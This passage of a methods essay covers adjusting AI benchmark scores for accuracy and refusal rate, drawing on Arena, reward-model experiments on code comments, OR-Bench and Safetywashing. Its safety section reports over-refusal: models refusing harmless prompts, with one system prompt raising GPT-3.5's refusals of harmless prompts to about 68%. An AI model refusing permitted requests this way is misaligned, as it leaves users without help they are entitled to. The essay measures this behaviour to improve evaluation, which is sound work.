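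Arena still uses the general method in 2026 and has extended it. In May it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and found two new biases. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Chen, Chiang and colleagues had already proposed a similar control for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* covers style control on a competing leaderboard. Arena released its ranking software as an open-source package in February 2026, so other evaluators can run similar fits on their own comparisons.

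An evaluator could treat refusals the same way, by adding a term for whether one model refused and the other didn't. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible feature. The β values would then compare the models as if they refused equally often. This can help show whether voters are simply punishing refusals, but it doesn't measure whether a model refuses the right questions.

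Sometimes the error rate should stay in the score. Until September 2026, Arena's steerability score for AI agents counted only what happened after a user corrected a mistake, so a model that made few mistakes got no credit for that. Arena then changed the score to cover every turn it could judge, and in October it made a similar change to a score for command-line errors.

### Choosing a method

A fitted curve is the only one of these methods that works when only accuracy, refusal rate and a finished score are available for each model, as on most public leaderboards. With item-level data, meaning a record of each question or vote, the choice depends mainly on what the score measures. If a prompt can change how often a model refuses, running at least two prompts is a useful check on any of the methods, because a measure of judgement should stay about the same when the refusal rate changes.

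| Method | Models needed | Item-level data | Effect of the rate known in theory? | Does refusal have to vary by prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | About 10 for a line, more for an isotonic curve | Not needed | No, the curve estimates it | No, but it helps to separate caution from differences between models |
| Equal refusal rates | One | A confidence for each answer | Yes for refusal, only partly for accuracy | Only if there are no confidences |
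| Kappa or CAPA | Two | Right or wrong on each question, plus the chosen option for CAPA | Yes, if errors fall at random | No |
| M-ratio | One | Two-choice answers with confidences | Yes, if signal detection theory holds | No |
| Covariate in the scoring model | Several, with many comparisons | Every vote or answer, with its features | No, the regression estimates it | No, but the covariate has to vary within models |

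## What the residual shows and how to report it

Whatever a score measures, its residuals from a fitted straight line have exactly zero correlation with accuracy across the models in the fit, and those from a rising isotonic curve have zero or negative correlation. Evaluators usually cite the lack of a relationship with accuracy as evidence that the residual measures the named ability better than the original score, but it doesn't support that conclusion because the fit guarantees it.

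The argument also depends on the premise that the subtracted part did not belong to the construct, the property the score is meant to measure. This premise can be false. Suppose that models that can answer more questions correctly are also better at judging which ones they can answer, as signal detection theory would suggest, and that a score measures this judgement perfectly. The table shows six imaginary models and a rising isotonic fit.

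| c | Judgement (equal to the score) | Expected score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | +0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 | +0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The covariate and the construct are correlated, a problem called entanglement, so removing one removes part of the other. The residuals therefore rank the model with the best judgement below the model at c = 0.10, whose judgement is half as good. An evaluator could also mistake the isotonic R² of 0.99 for proof that the score measures only accuracy.

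### Why the data can't settle it

A little algebra shows what the subtraction does. Let J be judgement and A accuracy, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. The score is

S = J + bA

where b is the amount of accuracy that leaks into the score. The least-squares slope of S on A is ρ + b, so subtracting the line leaves

S − (ρ + b)A = J − ρA

The leak has gone completely, but so has the part of judgement that goes along with accuracy. The correlations with true judgement are

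raw score: (1 + bρ)/√(1 + b² + 2bρ)  and  residual: √(1 − ρ²)

Here are two cases that an evaluator can't tell apart.

| | Leak only | Entanglement only |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, b | 0.75 | 0 |
| Correlation of judgement with accuracy, ρ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of the score with accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raw score's correlation with judgement | 0.8 | 1 |
| Residual's correlation with judgement | 1 | 0.8 |

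The evaluator sees only scores and accuracies, and accuracy accounts for 36% of the variance in scores in both columns. Subtracting the line turns a flawed measure of judgement into a perfect one in the left column, but turns a perfect measure into a flawed one in the right column. Testing more models would not show which case applies, because the two cases differ only in how accuracy relates to judgement, and the evaluator hasn't observed judgement separately.

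### Comments in computer code

The premise is safest when an experimenter controls the covariate. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, ran such an experiment on scores for individual items instead of whole models. They used a reward model, an AI model trained to rate answers as people would, to score short computer programs. For each of 353 programming problems, they prepared four solutions: a correct one, a buggy one, and a copy of each with added comments. Running the programs against the problems' own tests confirmed which solutions were correct and that the comments did not affect correctness.

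Weon and Kang then used a linear regression to predict each reward from several surface features of the text, and subtracted the prediction. They fitted the regression on problems other than the one being predicted.

| Effect on the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy, without comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
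| Correct minus buggy, with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |

The 95% intervals for the two remaining comment effects include zero but are wide (−0.110 to +0.031 for correct code), so Weon and Kang claim only that the adjustment weakened the effects. The margins between correct and buggy code changed by less than 0.01.

One problem asked for a program that cubes the numbers in a list. The reward model gave −0.955 to a commented program that raised them to the fourth power instead, and −0.984 to a correct program without comments. After the adjustment, the incorrect program had −1.556 and the correct one −1.424, so the correct program scored higher.

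Across all the problems, the reward model scored plain correct code above commented buggy code 50.7% of the time before the adjustment and 58.6% after it. But the rate at which it scored commented correct code above plain buggy code fell from 61.5% to 55.0%. The average of the two rates barely changed, so the adjustment reduced the bias against plain code without making the scores much better at separating correct code from buggy code.

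The margins remained after the subtraction because equal numbers of correct and buggy programs had comments. This made ρ zero by construction, so the subtraction had almost no correctness to remove.

The choice of covariate mattered even here. When Weon and Kang corrected only for length, the effect of adding docstrings (comments that describe what a program does) grew from +0.08 to +0.62 on correct code and from +0.15 to +0.68 on buggy code. If the correction was a straight line, it must have sloped downwards, so that subtracting it raised the scores of longer programs relative to shorter ones. The reward model gave programs higher scores when docstrings were added but lower scores when a single bare comment line was added, and no correction based on length alone can represent both effects. The fuller correction was also unreliable on comment styles it had not been fitted to. Of three such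 styles, it overshot on one, weakened the effect on another and strengthened it on the third.

### Gains on a slice, losses overall

Most evaluators can't edit the covariate and have to work with existing data. Weon and Kang studied this situation with SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. An AI model rated how relevant each of 8,000 sentences was to its question, and human annotators had marked which sentences contained the answer. The surface features included a sentence's length and the words it shared with the question. Weon and Kang measured agreement with the annotators as the chance that a sentence with the answer scores higher than one without it.

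They also built a predictor that used only surface features, and called the sentences it got wrong the slice.

| Sentences | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| The slice | 0.706 | 0.882 |
| All sentences | 0.932 | 0.836 |

The gain on the slice is repeatable. Weon and Kang fixed the procedure before scoring anything, and when they defined the slice with one annotator's labels and measured agreement with the others', the gain was 0.155 instead of 0.176. But the slice is bound to favour subtraction because it consists of the sentences on which the surface features are misleading. On the other sentences the features help, so removing them lowers agreement. In a simulation with no leak at all (b = 0), the adjustment still raised agreement on the slice from 0.903 to 0.987, while overall agreement fell from 0.973 to 0.748.

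An evaluator can't adjust only the new sentences where adjustment helps, because identifying them requires the labels. The evaluator could instead select sentences that the surface predictor rates as likely answers, but within that group the adjustment lowered agreement from 0.912 to 0.812.

Shared words are an example of a covariate whose status is unclear. A sentence that repeats the question's words may get a high rating just for repeating them, but it is also more likely to be relevant. Weon and Kang acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how much of the overlap reflects relevance.

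They used another simulation to vary the entanglement directly. The score was the construct plus 1.2 times the surface feature plus noise.

| Correlation between feature and construct | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 | 0.933 | 0.737 |

By the formulas above, adjusting a score with a leak of this size does more harm than good once the correlation exceeds about 0.5. The threshold is lower for a smaller leak, about 0.37 at b = 0.5 without noise.

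A high R² can be misleading because the choice of sample alone can produce it. In a last experiment, Weon and Kang returned to the code problems with three recent AI judges that showed no overall dependence on comments. They changed only which solutions went into the sample, so that correct programs mostly had comments and buggy ones mostly didn't. The judges still told correct from buggy code as well as before, but R², the share of score variance that the format features predicted, rose from zero to as much as 0.71. When comments and correctness overlapped completely, subtracting the prediction made the judges' scores favor correct code 27 to 33 percentage points less often.

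The checks that Weon and Kang ran before adjusting rejected these cases, but not because they detected the entanglement. In their simulations, equally harmful adjustments passed every check.

### What carries over to whole models

The algebra is the same whether S is the score of a sentence or of a language model, so an uncorrelated residual and a high isotonic R² are no better evidence of validity for models than for sentences. The effect sizes don't carry over. Weon and Kang's tests on natural data used small, older scoring models on English sentence pairs, and in four checks on newer AI judges, the dependence on surface features was below their threshold for adjusting.

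The four-prompt experiment by Pan and colleagues is the closest equivalent of the code test, and the Refusal Index (RI) mostly passed it. The cautious prompt corresponds to the added comments, and any change in the score is the leak. As with the comment styles, the result may not apply to caution that comes from training.

Accuracy has no such equivalent. An evaluator can't raise a model's correct-answer rate on a fixed set of questions without changing what the model knows or whether it answers. The evaluator can compare results on easy and hard questions, but this changes the questions, and the model may also be worse at judging whether it knows the answers to the hard ones. Claims to have removed the effect of accuracy will therefore usually rest on weaker evidence than claims to have removed the effect of refusal rate.

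Model scores lack two other advantages of item scores. Weon and Kang had 1,412 programs and a mechanical test of whether each was correct, while an evaluator may have 16 models and no independent label for any model's judgement. A slice of those 16 models would be too small to study.

### Safety scores and refusals

In safety tests, a refusal means that the model turned down a request because it seemed harmful, not because the model lacked the answer. The covariate, refusal rate, can then by definition be part of what the test is meant to measure, since refusing a harmful request usually counts as safe.

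*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 32 language models refused 600 toxic prompts and about 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones. Several large models had already refused the harmless prompts, so refusal rates on them are higher than in ordinary use. Across the 32 models, the two refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89. If an evaluator ranked the models on both rates, fitted a straight line predicting the toxic-prompt ranks from the harmless-prompt ranks, and subtracted it, this would remove 79% of the variance in the toxic-prompt ranks.

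Whether subtracting the curve removes a bias or part of what the score is meant to measure depends on the claim. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo refused 62% of the toxic prompts and 13% of the harmless ones. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling it to be both helpful and safe, it refused around 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones. If these are percentage points, the new rates are about 97% and 68%. If refusals of toxic prompts count as hits and refusals of harmless prompts as false alarms, d′ from signal detection theory is then roughly 1.4 both with and without the system prompt. The system prompt made the model refuse far more often but apparently did not make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

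A residual with caution removed would therefore hardly change, which is the correct result for a claim about discernment. But the share of toxic prompts that the model answered fell from 38% to about 3%, which anyone worried about misuse would consider a real improvement in safety. For a claim about safety, the evaluator should report the raw refusal rate on toxic prompts alongside the refusal rate on harmless prompts, since refusing harmless prompts makes the model less useful.

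Some differences between models remain after the adjustment. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo each refused 13% of the harmless prompts, but Cui and colleagues found the GPT-4 models much safer on the toxic ones. GPT-4-turbo's residual would correctly reflect this. Cui and colleagues also warn that refusal is "a false binary", because a model can give a useful reply that leaves out the dangerous part. A test that counts only refusals would mark such a reply to a toxic prompt as a failure, and adjusting the rates cannot correct that.

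### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how closely chat models' scores on safety benchmarks followed their general capability. They standardized the scores of 26 models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined them into the weighted sum that varied most across the models (the first principal component). They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

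Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench (which uses an AI grader) and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with the weighted sum. Ren and colleagues compared these with the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 0.675, and concluded that preference benchmarks largely measure capability. That average is somewhat too low for this comparison. The weighted sum accounts for 71% of the variance in the 12 capability benchmarks, so a typical one has a correlation of about 0.84 with it. MT-Bench's correlation is slightly lower than that and Chatbot Arena's is much lower, although both benchmarks clearly depend on capability.

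Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and pointed out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They were concerned that developers could present a larger model's higher score as progress in safety research. They did not subtract capability from the safety scores, but a residual is suited to checking that kind of claim, which depends on whether a technique improved safety by more than the usual gain from a more capable model.

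The residual doesn't suit a claim about how safe a model is to use. A more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions, which makes it safer, and subtracting the effect of capability would remove that benefit from the score. Capability can also make a model more dangerous, as Ren and colleagues note, because a more capable model gives more help to someone with bad intentions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the expected safety score rises with capability on every test.

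### The psychologists' case against partialling

Psychologists call this kind of adjustment partialling, and some of them have argued against it for decades. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, argue that the most underrated problem is knowing what the remainder measures. They illustrate how far it can drift from the original with the correlation between raw and residual scores, which is √(1 − r²) if r is the correlation between the score and the covariate. The value is 0.995 at r = 0.10 and 0.866 at r = 0.50. (For r = 0.90 they print 0.316, but the formula gives 0.436.)

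The same is true of an isotonic fit, with the isotonic R² in place of r². The earlier results for the 16 models on SimpleQA give these values.

| Score | Covariate | Isotonic R² | Correlation of residual with raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | c | 0.998 | 0.04 |
| C/A | c | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| RI | refusal rate | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| RI | c (rising curve) | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The F-score's residual has almost nothing in common with the F-score, so it would be misleading to call it an "adjusted F-score".

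Lynam and colleagues tested the effect using 332 prisoners' answers to questionnaires about two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression responds to a provocation, while proactive aggression is unprovoked and serves a purpose, such as getting money. The two scales correlated at 0.80. They compared how each scale related to 14 other measures, mostly of personality, before and after removing the other scale. They summarized the similarity between two such profiles in a coefficient whose maximum is 1.

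| Profiles compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Raw proactive and raw reactive | 0.98 |
| Raw proactive and its own residual | 0.41 |
| Raw reactive and its own residual | 0.87 |
| The two residuals | 0.02 |

The two raw scales resembled each other more than either resembled its own residual. Raw proactive aggression correlated with fearlessness, for example, but its residual did not. A psychologist who used the residual to describe proactive aggression would therefore be describing something else.

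Specialists are not good at guessing what a residual measures. In *Perils of Partialing*, clinical, social and personality psychologists predicted how residuals of familiar measures, such as anxiety and depression, would relate to basic personality traits, and their predictions were poor overall.

Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores* that partialling is unwise, with rare exceptions. They prefer to define and measure a construct so that it needs no adjustment. In AI evaluation, this is a reason to work on measures like RI or comparisons at equal refusal rates before trying to correct a score that consists mostly of accuracy.

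Research on ageing has revealed another problem with residuals. Researchers estimate a person's cognitive resilience as the residual left after predicting mental performance from brain damage. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* explains that among people with equal performance, higher resilience then just means more brain damage. The same holds for language models if the fitted curve rises with accuracy. Of two models with the same raw score, the one with the larger residual got fewer questions right. A buyer who used the residual to break the tie would choose that model because it is less accurate.

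### The case for partialling

Stoeber and Gaudreau (2016), in *The Advantages of Partialling Perfectionistic Strivings and Perfectionistic Concerns*, defend partialling in research on perfectionism. Strivings are efforts to achieve a perfect result, and concerns are fears about the consequences of falling short. Hill had argued that strivings and concerns share what makes them perfectionistic, and that removing concerns from strivings therefore leaves only ordinary ambition.

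Stoeber and Gaudreau reply that strivings and concerns can each be defined without the other. Two students may both aim for full marks in an exam when only one of them worries about missing them. The two traits usually correlate at no more than 0.60, which means they share at most 36% of their variance. In two studies that asked people to classify themselves, 37% to 46% chose strivings without concerns. Stoeber and Gaudreau agree with Hill that the residual needs its own interpretation, but they consider partialling essential for finding out what is unique to each trait.

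Judgement passes the test of definition because accuracy is not part of what "judgement" means. A model that knows very little could still recognise exactly which questions it can answer. Safety, in the sense of not helping with harmful requests, fails the test when refusal is the covariate, at least on evaluations that treat refusing as the only safe reply.

Passing the test isn't enough to show that a residual measures the construct better. In the entanglement-only case above, judgement and accuracy are separate properties, but the residual is still the worse measure of judgement. When the two are defined separately, the residual can be read as a model's judgement relative to models with the same accuracy, but not as the amount of judgement it has. The relative measure is useful for asking whether a training method improved judgement by more than the usual gain from added knowledge.

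### What to report

Weon and Kang recommend reporting any gain on a slice together with the change in overall agreement, and presenting the adjusted score alongside the raw one, never as a replacement. Their procedure can also lead to reporting no adjusted score. The list below adapts this approach to residuals for whole models.

| Report | Include | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | An interval, for every model | How well the model did on this test |
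| Rates | c, r, the number of questions and the prompt | Whether two models reached their scores in the same way |
| Curve | The covariate, the type of curve, its direction, and when the evaluator chose the direction | None by itself, but readers can repeat the fit |
| Baseline set | Every model and setting, and whether the judged model's family is among them | "Above expectation" compared with these models only |
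| Isotonic R² | The average value that pure noise would give | How much of the score a monotone function of the rate could reproduce, not whether the rate contaminates it |
| Residual | An interval that covers the curve as well as the score | That the model scored above or below others with the same rate |
| Outside check | The raw score's and the residual's correlations with a separate measure of the ability | That the residual measures the ability better, if it follows the separate measure more closely than the raw score does |

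Only the outside check, which compares the scores with a separate measure, addresses the missing premise. That measure should not be another function of c and r, and whoever produces it should not see the scores first. To measure judgement, the evaluator could use the slower method of asking each question 100 times and checking whether the model answers more often when it is right. This measure may also rise with accuracy, which would favour the raw score, so the evaluator should run it on questions of several levels of difficulty.

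With few models, the check may be inconclusive. For 16 models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.93, which is too wide to separate most raw scores from their residuals. The evaluator can then still publish the residual as a comparison with similar models, but should not call it a better measure of the ability. If there is good independent evidence that the rate and the ability are correlated, it is better to leave the residual out.

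Most of the list is already in the earlier results for Qwen3-235B on SimpleQA, including a C/A residual of +0.17 from a straight line, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.41. The evaluator would add the model's refusal rate, about 0.36, and note that three of the 15 baseline models are also from the Qwen family. As a partial outside check, the model's average RI in Pan and colleagues' results is not above the line for its accuracy. An evaluator could fairly say that Qwen3-235B has one of the two highest attempted accuracies in the group, but not that this accuracy is higher than its correct-answer rate predicts, or that the model is unusually good at refusing questions it would get wrong.
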